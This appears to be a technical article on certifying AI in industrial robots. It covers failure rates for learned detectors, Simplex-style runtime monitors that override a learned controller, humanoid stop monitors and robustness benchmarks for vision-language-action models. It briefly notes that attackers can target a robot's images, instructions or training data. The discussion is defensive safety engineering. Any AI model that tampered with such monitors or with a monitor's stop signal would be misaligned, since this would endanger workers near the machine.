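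Finally, the model's performance depends on how closely the factory resembles its training data. New lamps or a replacement camera can degrade performance without any part failing. TR 5469 also describes a case in which a model uses a distance sensor to judge whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If the factory speeds up the machine, a distance that used to be safe becomes unsafe, even though the sensor readings look the same.

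Much of the conventional procedure still applies to the rest of the system. Engineers can review the compiled code and software libraries by existing methods. They can also calculate a PFHD for random faults in the camera's electronics and the processor. If the calculation covers only the electronics, a camera system could have a very low PFHD and still overlook one worker in 1,000.

### Can a model's mistakes have a failure rate?

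Treating a model's mistakes as a failure rate would make them easy to fit into the standards. A reasonable argument for doing so is that even a deterministic model meets situations that vary unpredictably, so its misses occur at some average frequency. TR 5469 accepts that developers who can't prove a function correct may derive an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system and justify it with tests. It calls extending such statistical assumptions from hardware to AI "a relatively novel approach".

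If a worker enters the casting cell every ten minutes, there are six entries an hour. A detector that misses one entry in 1,000 would fail 0.006 times an hour on average, which is 6,000 times the upper limit for PL d. To stay within that limit, it could miss at most one entry in 6 million. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take a very large number of trials.

The result also depends on how often people enter. With one entry a day instead of six an hour, the same model would have a failure rate 144 times lower, although each person who enters would face the same chance of being overlooked. A model may also miss a worker in one image and find them in the next, whereas a broken scanner stays broken until someone notices. To count the model's failures, people first have to decide how many consecutive misses make one.

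More seriously, misses are not spread evenly. Suppose a model overlooks one worker in 1,000 because of the colour of that worker's overalls. If everyone enters equally often, the average miss rate is one in 1,000, but this worker is unprotected on every entry. If the factory buys overalls in that colour for everyone, the model misses everyone. For this reason, TR 5469 ties any statistical bound to the assumption that the test data sufficiently resemble the data in operation.

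Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions. Contactors wear faster under heavier loads, and the two standards gave figures for the same pair of contactors that differed by a factor of five. So a figure shouldn't be rejected just because it holds only under stated conditions. But engineers know which conditions wear out a contactor and can limit them, whereas the developer of a detector may not know that the colour of a worker's overalls affects detection until somebody is hurt.

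It may also be wrong to count a model's missed detections in the PFHD. A light curtain has a *detection capability*, the size of the smallest object it reliably detects, which engineers specify and test separately from the failure rate of its electronics. The beam spacing determines this size, so any larger solid object in the field will interrupt a beam. A model's ability to recognise people is the same kind of property, but no comparable geometry guarantees it, so it has to be estimated from data.

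It therefore makes more sense to state a model's miss rate per approach, for declared conditions of use and with results for difficult groups of cases, and to report it separately from the PFHD of the electronics. Adding the two would hide how much the total depends on who enters the cell and how often. TR 5469 also advises testers to include rare but dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, which makes the addition even less suitable. Such testing helps find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate no longer estimates how often the model fails in the factory unless someone weights the cases back to their real frequencies.

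### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its role in the system, called the *usage level*, and by how well existing methods can deal with the technology. The examples here apply the usage levels to the casting cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A trained detector stops the arm when it finds a person |
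| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make decisions automatically | A model alerts maintenance staff to a dirty scanner window |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | A language model writes the code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A planner keeps the arm away from the open side, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
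| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A model finds castings in the bin |

Whether a model belongs in level C or D can depend on its indirect effects. TR 5469 gives AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C. If a model that finds castings causes jams that bring workers into the cell, the scanner has to protect people more often. The designer should then treat the model as level C rather than D, even though it sends no signal to the scanner.

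The *technology class* depends on the methods available for reducing risk. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, such as a simple linear function whose parameters they can check by hand. Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known. According to TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III.

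At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class, and the model may keep learning in operation. At all other levels, the model must finish learning before use. At these levels, Class I components can follow existing standards, while Class II components need an "appropriate set of requirements". According to TR 5469, no suitable set is known for Class III.

To build the set for Class II, developers choose desirable properties for three stages: collecting data, training the model and producing outputs. They then select methods for each property, define acceptance criteria and combine the results in an overall argument. One annex of TR 5469 applies this process to a neural network, with properties such as robustness and verifiability. For verifiability, developers define what counts as a correct output, which inputs the tests must cover and when testing may stop. The annex places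 the network in Class II because it gives methods for the properties it identifies.

The scheme is good for identifying which uses need special evidence, but much less so for deciding whether that evidence is sufficient. TR 5469 sets no general numerical limit for an acceptable detector, and two assessors who disagree about a test method could place the same model in different classes. TR 5469 is also a technical report, so its guidance is not binding.

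ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, a technical specification, which can contain requirements that a maker can claim to have met. According to the IET, the requirements would cover data faults, confidence levels and monitoring in operation. The draft thus favours statistical evidence for learned components, but this doesn't settle whether the results can be included in a safety function's probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD).

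Part 3 of the draft contains examples of application. Its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives the stage as 30.60, meaning that the comment period on the committee draft has closed, which happened on 11 April 2026. The content can still change before publication. For now, a company that wants a trained detector to reach PL d has to build its own argument from TR 5469 and the older standards, and persuade an assessor to accept it.

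## Keeping the AI outside the safety function

A company can use a trained model whose reliability it can't demonstrate, as long as something else protects people whatever the model does. This is the most common way to bring AI into an industrial robot. In the casting cell, the laser scanner already protects people regardless of which software moves the arm, so engineers need to rate only the scanner, the safety controller and the contactors, using existing methods.

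*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general approach, in which the protective layer does not depend on how the main controller works. A more complex controller doesn't make the layer harder to verify, and engineers don't have to verify the layer again each time they change the controller. This matters for trained models, which developers retrain often. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

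A fighter jet incident illustrates the idea, with a human as the unreliable controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A collision avoidance system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

### The switching scheme

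The best-known version of this approach is the *Simplex architecture*, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides into three parts. An advanced controller, which can be a learned component, proposes each action. A simpler fallback controller can keep the robot safe, though it may do the job slowly or not at all. Decision logic checks the robot's state and the proposed action, and switches control to the fallback if the action could lead to danger. This logic is a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that watches the robot in operation and triggers a safe response when the robot reaches a limit.

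An arm's fallback is usually to brake to a standstill. If the arm in the casting cell must not cross a boundary on the open side, the monitor has to act before the arm reaches that boundary, because the arm needs room to brake. Hobbs and colleagues therefore call a state *safe* only if it breaks no limit now and the controller can keep the robot within its limits in future. For example, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall is not in a safe state, even though it has not hit anything yet.

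The braking distance determines which states are safe. An arm that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) to stop from speed v, so at distance d from the boundary its highest safe speed is √(2ad). With the braking rate used earlier (from 1 m/s to standstill in 0.4 s, or 2.5 m/s²), the arm may move at 1 m/s when 20 cm away but only at 0.5 m/s when 5 cm away. If the monitor and brakes take 20 milliseconds to respond, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels another 2 cm before braking begins, so the monitor has to act at 22 cm.

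The system needs a separate rule for returning control from the fallback to the advanced controller. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback keeps control permanently in the traditional scheme. This is safe but leaves the robot idle. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a software framework for robots, includes a checked way to return control, which keeps the loss of performance small. Among industrial products, the mobile robot in MiR's *Safety functions overview* resumes automatically two seconds after its protective field clears, whereas the casting cell requires someone to press a reset button because a worker could be standing between the scanner's field and the arm.

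Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural controller during operation, after it proposes an unsafe action. TR 5469 permits retraining during operation only at usage level D, which excludes controllers that affect how often the safety function has to act.

### When the scheme works

The fallback has to succeed from every state in which it might take over. If the fallback is to brake a robot arm, engineers can calculate in advance whether it will succeed. For more complicated fallbacks, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. The paper proves that the architecture is safe and shows in a case study that it prevents collisions within groups of F-16s, although the neural controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands.

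Such proofs hold only if the robot behaves like its model, and a learned component can change that behaviour without altering the safety layer. MiR's robot stops within its protective field only if the payload, centre of mass, inertia and floor friction are within specification. If the grasp planner in the casting cell lifts two castings that are stuck together, the arm carries twice the intended load and may need more room to brake than the monitor allows. The designer has to use the heaviest possible load in the calculation or have the safety controller check the weight.

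The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. An arm's position and speed come from encoders in its joints, which manufacturers can duplicate and compare. A person's position is harder to measure. If the monitor gets it from a trained camera system, the safety function depends on AI again and the scheme loses its main advantage.

The learned component must not be able to change the monitor's limits or block its stop signal. Running the two on separate hardware is the simplest way to ensure this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule anew for each system.

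### The price in needless stops

A monitor that must never act too late will often act unnecessarily. Suppose 20 people an hour cut through the scanner's field on their way past the casting cell, and each stop takes eight seconds of production time. The cell loses 160 seconds an hour, or 4.4% of its production, although nobody is in danger.

Sensors with a limited view make this worse. Knut Sandven, chief executive of the sensor maker Sonair, explains in Wessling (2026), *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, that a conventional laser scanner sees only one horizontal slice at about leg height. It misses the upper body of a person leaning towards the robot, so integrators compensate with large margins and low speeds. Sandven sells an alternative to these scanners, but their limited field of view is not in dispute.

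In a project for Hitachi, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS measured the trade-off between safety and productivity for a learned motion planner. A simulated arm had to carry a workpiece to its goal without hitting a worker who entered in various ways. According to the institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, the researchers surrounded the planner with several protective measures and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together raised it further. In some scenarios, the measures intervened although the planner would have finished safely alone. Fraunhofer IKS calls the resulting loss of productivity acceptable, but its account gives neither the safety rate nor the success rate, so a factory can't judge whether the loss would be acceptable for its own use.

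Needless stops can also reduce safety. An interrupted movement can cause a jam that someone has to enter the cell to clear, and a safety layer that stops production too often gives staff a reason to bypass it.

### What two certificates cover

Sonair's ADAR One is an ultrasonic sensor that can serve as the detecting part of such a layer. It covers a 180° by 180° field up to 5 metres away and is meant to work as an independent layer beneath a robot's cameras and AI, according to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*.

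The notified body exida issued the *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) on 29 June 2026. It covers one safety function: detecting whether a person, body part or hazardous object larger than the sensor's detection capability is in a protective zone, so that the machine enters or stays in a safe state. The certificate applies to one hardware version (SPN1025A v1.3.5) and one software version (2.0.0). The sensor is rated PL d and is suitable for functions up to SIL 2.

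The sensor's self-tests help it reach this level. Dangerous faults occur at a rate of 2,951 per billion hours, or about one in 39 years of continuous operation. The self-tests catch 95% of them and stop the machine. The remaining 150 per billion hours give a PFHD of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one undetected dangerous fault in about 760 years. The sensor uses the single-channel Category 2 architecture, which can reach PL d, as can the two-channel Category 3 (Texas Instruments, 2025). Sensory Robotics' SR-1, a monitoring system for fenceless robots, uses Category 3 and has a similar PFHD of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*.

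These rates don't include cases where a fault-free sensor fails to detect a person. How well ultrasound detects an object depends on the object's size and how strongly it reflects sound. The existing standard for protective sensors, IEC 61496, defines its test objects in optical terms. Sandven told Wessling that Sonair had to reformulate the detection tests for sound, using IEC 62998, a newer standard not tied to one sensing technology. An integrator therefore has to check the declared detection capability as well as the performance level.

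The certificate also leaves the rest of the cell to the integrator. It requires a failure calculation for the complete safety function, including every other product in it, and Sonair's *ADAR One EU Declaration of Conformity* describes the sensor as "part of a safety-related control system". The sensor comes with a rating, but someone still has to set the size of the zone and measure how long the robot takes to stop. New Equipment Digest therefore goes too far when it writes that integrators can add the sensor without a custom safety case for each deployment.

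The Mantis MR-1 is a complete arm with a built-in system that detects objects within range and adjusts the arm's speed. It carries 5 kg, reaches 900 mm and moves at up to 10 m/s without a fence. Werner reports in *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot* that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, certified the arm under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. It has 47 safety functions, all at PL d, compared with 17 in common industrial robots by the maker's count.

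At 10 m/s, an arm moves one metre in 0.1 s, farther than the MR-1 can reach. If the MR-1's detection and control took 0.1 s, as assumed for the casting cell, it would have to slow down well before a person came within reach. "Fenceless at 10 m/s" can therefore apply when nobody is near, but hardly when someone is working beside the arm.

The MR-1's certificate applies to the arm as a product. ISO describes the robot covered by ISO 10218-1 as an "incomplete machine" because it has no tool, workpiece or task yet. ISO 10218-2 and the integrator's risk assessment cover those.

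This certificate also does not prove that a learned detector can reach PL d. Leonida (2026), in *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety*, writes that the arm uses AI to perceive its surroundings in three dimensions, and Mantis uses the term "Physical AI". It is unclear from either description whether a trained model is part of the certified detection or only helps plan movements around obstacles.

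### Hazards the layer misses

A safety layer protects people only from dangers that its limits cover. Suppose a layer limits the arm's contact force to 100 newtons. At that force, a padded gripper touching a worker over 10 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 0.1 newtons per square millimetre, while a blade touching two square millimetres exerts 50, which is 500 times as much. If a learned planner can choose tools from a rack, it can pick the blade and injure someone without exceeding the force limit. A coded tool holder can identify the attached tool to the safety controller, which can then select a lower limit, but that identification becomes part of the safety function and needs a performance level too.

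Stopping the arm doesn't stop a casting that has already left the gripper. If one slips out at a height of 1.5 metres while the arm swings at 2 m/s, it falls for about 0.55 seconds and lands 1.1 metres further on. A hard protective stop can also shake a part loose if the planner chose a poor grip. A higher fence, a lower speed or a gripper that holds its load when the power fails can help.

Other movements are harmless in one context and dangerous in another. The arm may set a casting half over the edge of the tray, and the casting then falls on the worker's foot when they lift the tray. The arm moves slowly, stays within its boundary and is stationary when the injury happens. With a vision-language-action model, the range of such mistakes grows with the range of instructions. A robot told to clear a bench might put a can of solvent next to a heater.

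To enforce a rule against placing castings where they can fall, the monitor would have to recognise the casting, the edge of the tray and their relative positions, which usually requires a trained vision system. The more of the scene the monitor has to recognise, the more it resembles the AI component it was meant to supervise. For now it is more practical to restrict the task, for example by using a high-rimmed tray, permitting only a fixed list of objects and keeping solvents away from the robot.

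### When stopping is itself dangerous

Two-legged robots are the exception to the assumption made so far that a robot is safe once it stands still. If a safety controller cuts the power in mid-step, the robot can fall onto the person the stop was supposed to protect.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to find out how much of a humanoid's safety function existing methods can rate. They built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell around a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, which carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the light beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a stop command over a radio protocol designed for safety signals. The robot then had to come to a balanced stand and wait for a manual reset. If the radio messages stopped, it had to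 do the same on its own.

The robot also had its own laser-based obstacle stop. Ding and colleagues left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level or its independence from the rest of the robot.

The light curtain, input module and safety controller are certified products of types that can reach PL e. Ding and colleagues did not calculate a PFHD for this cell, but methods for doing so exist. For the steps on the robot itself, they could measure only the time taken.

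| Step | Time (ms) | Can existing methods rate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 | Yes |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 | Yes |
| Radio link transmits the command | 30–39 measured, 192 at most | Yes |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 | No |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 | No |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, using the measured radio delay. If the connection is lost, the robot notices only after a 192-millisecond timeout, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 metres in the shorter time and 2.0 metres in the longer one. The light curtain would have to stand at least that far from the robot, plus an allowance for reaching through the beams and for the robot walking towards the person. Both distances are greater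 than the cell's shorter side.

The researchers cut radio contact in four ways, such as switching off the access point or disconnecting the antenna, and ran three trials of each. The robot reached a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but a robot that fell in one of five such stops would still complete twelve trials without falling about 7% of the time. Ding and colleagues leave reliability and stopping distances to a follow-up study.

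### Why the robot's reaction has no rating

In the Siemens emergency stop used earlier for the PFHD calculation, two contactors cut the power. The G1 instead relies on a radio receiver, an ordinary onboard computer and the maker's balancing software. No one has established how often this combination fails dangerously, what share of its faults it detects, or whether a single fault could disable all of it. The computer is not safety-rated. Ding and colleagues ran a standard industrial control program on it to receive the stop command, which makes the interface easier to assess but does not make it certifiable.

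Even with better hardware, the stop would remain difficult to specify. The robot can slow down quickly if both feet are on the ground when the command arrives, but if one foot is in the air, it first has to put that foot down in a suitable place. Stopping too abruptly can push the robot beyond what its balance control can correct, so a faster stop is not always safer. After the stop, the software has to keep working for as long as the robot stands, whereas a brake can hold a robot arm without any software.

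The Simplex scheme thus loses its simple, trusted fallback, because balancing takes software as complex as walking does. Until someone can safety-rate the balancing reaction, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the robot to walking speeds it can recover from and guarding against a fall by physical means. A fence placed beyond the reach of a falling robot would protect people, but it would also keep them away from a machine meant to work among them.

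Another approach is to choose a better safe state. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid that it designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, but it still has to keep its balance as it kneels, so that movement would need its own reliability figure.

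### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a humanoid can stop safely from only some states, a monitor could stop it before it leaves them. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this for a G1 that carries an object from a conveyor cart to another place and puts it down. A state counts as *safely stoppable* if the fallback controller is likely enough to bring the robot from there to a stable stance within a set time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving beyond its limit.

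Testing these stops on a real robot would wreck it, so the researchers recorded states during normal operation, replayed them in a simulator, and noted whether a stop triggered from each state succeeded. Most states are easy to stop from, and the network learns little from them. The training method therefore collects more examples from the regions where the network makes the most mistakes. Trained on about 7,300 examples chosen this way, the network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states, compared with 78.3% when trained on about 7,200 evenly spread examples.

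Adjusting the alarm threshold trades missed dangers against needless stops. In simulation, three of the settings gave these results:

| Setting | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Balanced | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Permissive | 81.5% | 98.9% |

At the cautious setting, the monitor would raise an alarm in 38% of the states from which the robot could have stopped safely. On five new runs with the physical robot, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. A network trained on more examples, spread evenly, performed similarly, at 93.3% and 77.3%, so the sampling method's main advantage on real data is that it needs fewer examples.

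The monitor's accuracy also depends on floor friction. With higher friction in the simulator, it recognised only 74.7% of the unsafe states instead of 88.8%, because the robot tripped in ways missing from the training data. Changes to the damping and motor settings made almost no difference. A factory that lays rubber matting could therefore cause the monitor to miss more unsafe states, even if nothing on the robot changes.

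Sun and colleagues are mistaken in arguing that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the requirements of SIL 2. IEC 61508 allows a SIL 2 function to fail on up to one in 100 demands only if demands occur no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, including most of those on machines, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot entered an unsafe state ten times an hour and the monitor missed 0.6% of them, it would miss one about every 17 hours. Most misses would do no harm, because nobody would need the robot to stop at that moment, but dangerous misses would still be far more frequent than SIL 2 allows. The percentage also leaves out hardware faults and comes from one task in one place.

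Three of the Siemens researchers worked on both studies, and the later one is more cautious. Ding and colleagues write that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but doesn't by itself provide the failure rate or diagnostic coverage that certification requires. For now, it is best used as an additional measure to make falls rarer, inside a cell that would protect people even if the robot fell.

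### The draft standard for balancing robots

No published standard yet sets requirements for a factory robot that has to balance. The British standards body BSI explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to factories. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap.

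In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that the committee's members had begun to comment on it. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), summarising a guide for buyers, reported in September that it was still unpublished and had no publication date. Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would put publication in mid-2028. DIN opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the text as a European and German standard as well.

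The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that the public can't freely enter. It excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely, so it wouldn't cover some of today's remotely steered humanoids. It also excludes hazards from loads such as molten metal and acids.

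Novanta reports that the working group wants to specify safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. This avoids fixing today's balancing methods in a standard, but makers and assessors must then agree on what evidence shows that a robot will stay upright. Part 1 covers only the robot itself. ISO plans a Part 2 for integrating such robots into a workplace, where the tool, the load and the distance to people have to be settled.

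## What robustness means for a robot and how it is measured

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025) calls an AI system robust if it keeps performing equally well "under any circumstances". No robot can do this literally, since every ordinary camera fails in complete darkness. To make a testable claim, engineers have to specify what *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*.

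### Filling the blanks for a factory

The first blank is the aspect of performance that must be maintained. In the casting cell, it could be the share of castings the camera system finds, the error in their estimated positions, or the share that reach the tray. The choice matters because improving one figure can worsen another. A person detector set to react to fainter shapes finds more workers in dim light, but it also stops the arm for more pallet trucks. Tamponi and colleagues recommend choosing by the consequences of each kind of error. A person detector must maintain its detection rate even if needless stops increase, while a part finder can safely skip a doubtful casting and try again.

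The second blank is a list of changes. For the casting cell it might look like this:

| Change | Possible effect | Performance to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Low sun or a failed lamp hides the edges of castings | Castings found |
| Dust | A film on the lens blurs the image a little more each week | Castings found, over several weeks |
| Reflective parts | Highlights on shiny castings look like edges | Position error |
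| Moved camera | A knocked mount shifts all estimated positions | Position error |
| New workwear | Overalls blend in with the floor | People detected, if a trained camera protects them |
| Worn gripper | Castings slip although the vision system located them correctly | Castings that reach the tray |
| Reworded instruction | The robot does the wrong task or none | Correct task completed |
| Deliberate interference | Someone manipulates what the robot sees or is told | All of the above |

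If a camera 1.5 metres above the bin turns by just one degree, its position estimates shift by about 2.6 cm, which is enough for a gripper to miss. Testing the vision model alone is not enough, because that can't reveal problems such as a worn gripper.

### Four ways to measure robustness

*Local robustness* concerns a single input. For a model f that assigns a label to an image x, it requires that

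f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x′ is an altered version of the image, ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the alteration, and ε is the largest alteration allowed. For example, no pixel may become brighter or darker by more than 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. If the output is a number, such as a casting's position, it must change by no more than a stated amount, for instance 2 mm.

Part 2 of the same series (ISO, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a car that the model must still label "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Such a guarantee covers only that picture, not other pictures of cars. A limit on pixel changes also excludes most of the image changes that occur in a factory. If a camera moves just enough to shift the image by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of a bright casting can change by 200 brightness levels, although a person would notice no difference.

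*Average performance under disturbance* is the success rate over many inputs and changes. Testers usually report it with the drop from the success rate in normal conditions. The average depends on how often each change occurs. The camera system from the earlier example misses about 0.6% of workers when a tenth of approaches happen in dim light. If the factory adds a night shift and that share rises to half, the same model misses about 2.6%.

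*Worst-case performance* is the lowest success rate under any of the listed changes. If a robot succeeds 99% of the time under nine changes and 40% under a tenth, its average is 93% but its worst case is 40%. The worst case is the better measure for deliberate interference, because an attacker looks for the weakest point. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can target a robot's images, its instructions or its training data. The true worst case may be lower than the measured one, because a test includes only some of the possible changes.

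*Consistency* is how often repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result. Runs can differ because of camera noise, or because some vision-language-action models generate movements from random starting numbers. Suppose two robots each succeed in 90% of their picks. The first has a 90% chance on every pick, so it completes five in a row from the same starting position 59% of the time. The second always succeeds from nine starting positions and always fails from a tenth, so it completes five in a row from 90% of the positions. The second robot is easier to fix, because engineers can find the bad position and avoid it.

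### Robustness in control theory

Control engineers have long used "robustness" in a stricter sense. They model the arm mathematically, assume that the real arm differs from the model by no more than a stated amount, and design a controller that works for every arm within that limit.

The braking calculation from the casting cell shows the principle. An arm that brakes at 2.5 m/s² stops from 1 m/s within 20 cm. If the moving mass may be up to 20% greater than planned and the braking force stays the same, the arm needs up to 24 cm. This calculation covers every mass up to that limit, so nobody has to test each one. It no longer applies if someone fits a tool heavy enough to push the mass past the limit.

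A vision model has no comparable limit. An engineer can weigh a tool, but there is no known scale on which new overalls differ from old ones by 20%. "Robust" therefore describes a proven property of the controller but usually only a test result for the vision model. A robust controller will still move the gripper to the wrong place if the vision system supplies the wrong position.

### Tests of robot models in changed scenes

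The most detailed published results for vision-language-action models come from simulation. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models and variants that completed between 76.5% and 97.6% of a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, then changed one aspect of the scene at a time. The benchmark they built from this work contains 10,030 test tasks. These are the success rates of five of the models, in per cent:

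| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
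| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Success in the unchanged scene is a poor predictor of success under changed conditions. π0 beats π0-fast by 9 percentage points in the unchanged scene but trails it by 51 points when the camera moves. A model's average across the seven changes can also be much higher than its worst result. OpenVLA-OFT averages 73%, but its success rate falls to 37% under one of the changes.

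A second camera on the robot's wrist helps a great deal because it moves with the gripper and keeps a close view of the object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, three models with a wrist camera still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks.

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest doubled the camera's distance or swung it up to 75 degrees around the scene. A knocked camera in a factory usually moves much less, so the camera results may overstate the effect of an everyday bump.

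Changes can also make each other's effects worse. Suppose a model succeeds 97% of the time normally, 60% with a moved camera and 77% with a noisy image. If each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, the model would succeed about 48% of the time with both (0.60 × 0.77 / 0.97). Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition, and success rates were consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts. In a factory, dim light and a dusty lens can easily occur together.

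After further training on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a different position. The same automated method generated the training and test scenes, so the gains show that the model learned to handle these kinds of change but give little evidence of how it would handle others.

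Newer models also handle some changes much better than others. On the same benchmark, π0.5 lost only 0.8 points under changed lighting, according to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). That paper's own model, w²VLA, lost 1.6 points under changed lighting and 0.5 under image noise, but fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

Several groups are working on making robots robust to changes in camera position. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) proposes adapting existing models to a new camera position without retraining them. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) demonstrates a real robot that keeps track of the camera's position while someone moves the camera by hand.

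*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used another simulator, with 28 tasks, 19 kinds of change and 200 attempts for each combination. It compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller model trained only on demonstrations of these tasks. Changes to the scene's appearance or camera position lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 points on average and π0.5's by between 8 and 10. But in unchanged scenes, ACT completed only 29% of the one-arm tasks and 45% of the two-arm tasks, and π0.5 completed 21% and 13%. The success rate of a model that rarely succeeds cannot fall far, so a small drop does not by itself show that the model is robust.

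They also ran ACT on a real arm, with 20 attempts for each of 35 combinations of task and condition. The simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49).

### Models that ignore their instructions

A robot can cope with reworded instructions without understanding them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewording the instruction lowered success rates relatively little. But when Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they changed the target, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry on with the original task. It had learned which movement goes with which scene and barely used the words.

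ACT behaved similarly in tests by Morgan and colleagues. It performed almost as well with random English words as with the correct instruction, and they suspect that it ignores language altogether. π0.5 does respond to language, so changes in wording affect it more. On two-arm tasks, in relative terms, paraphrasing the instruction lowered its success rate by 64%, and random words lowered it by 91%.

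Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that almost all models ignore their instructions. In their results, rewording the instructions lowered the models' scores by 14 to 50 points, whereas a model that ignored the words completely would have lost nothing. But their experiment does show that performance can be stable for a bad reason, and that finding the reason takes a separate test.

### How ready the models are for industry

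The survey by Kube and colleagues covers many more models (324), but a language model rated them from published papers, without any tests. The highest-rated model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, or 12%. Of those 18, eight concerned adaptability, one safety and one robustness. Across all models, 17.2% met at least one criterion for robustness and reliability, and 3.4% met at least one for safety and compliance.

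The papers mention robustness far more often than they demonstrate it. The language model found relevant information on robustness to the environment in 99% of them, but judged that only 4.3% met the criterion, compared with 49% for handling multiple tasks.

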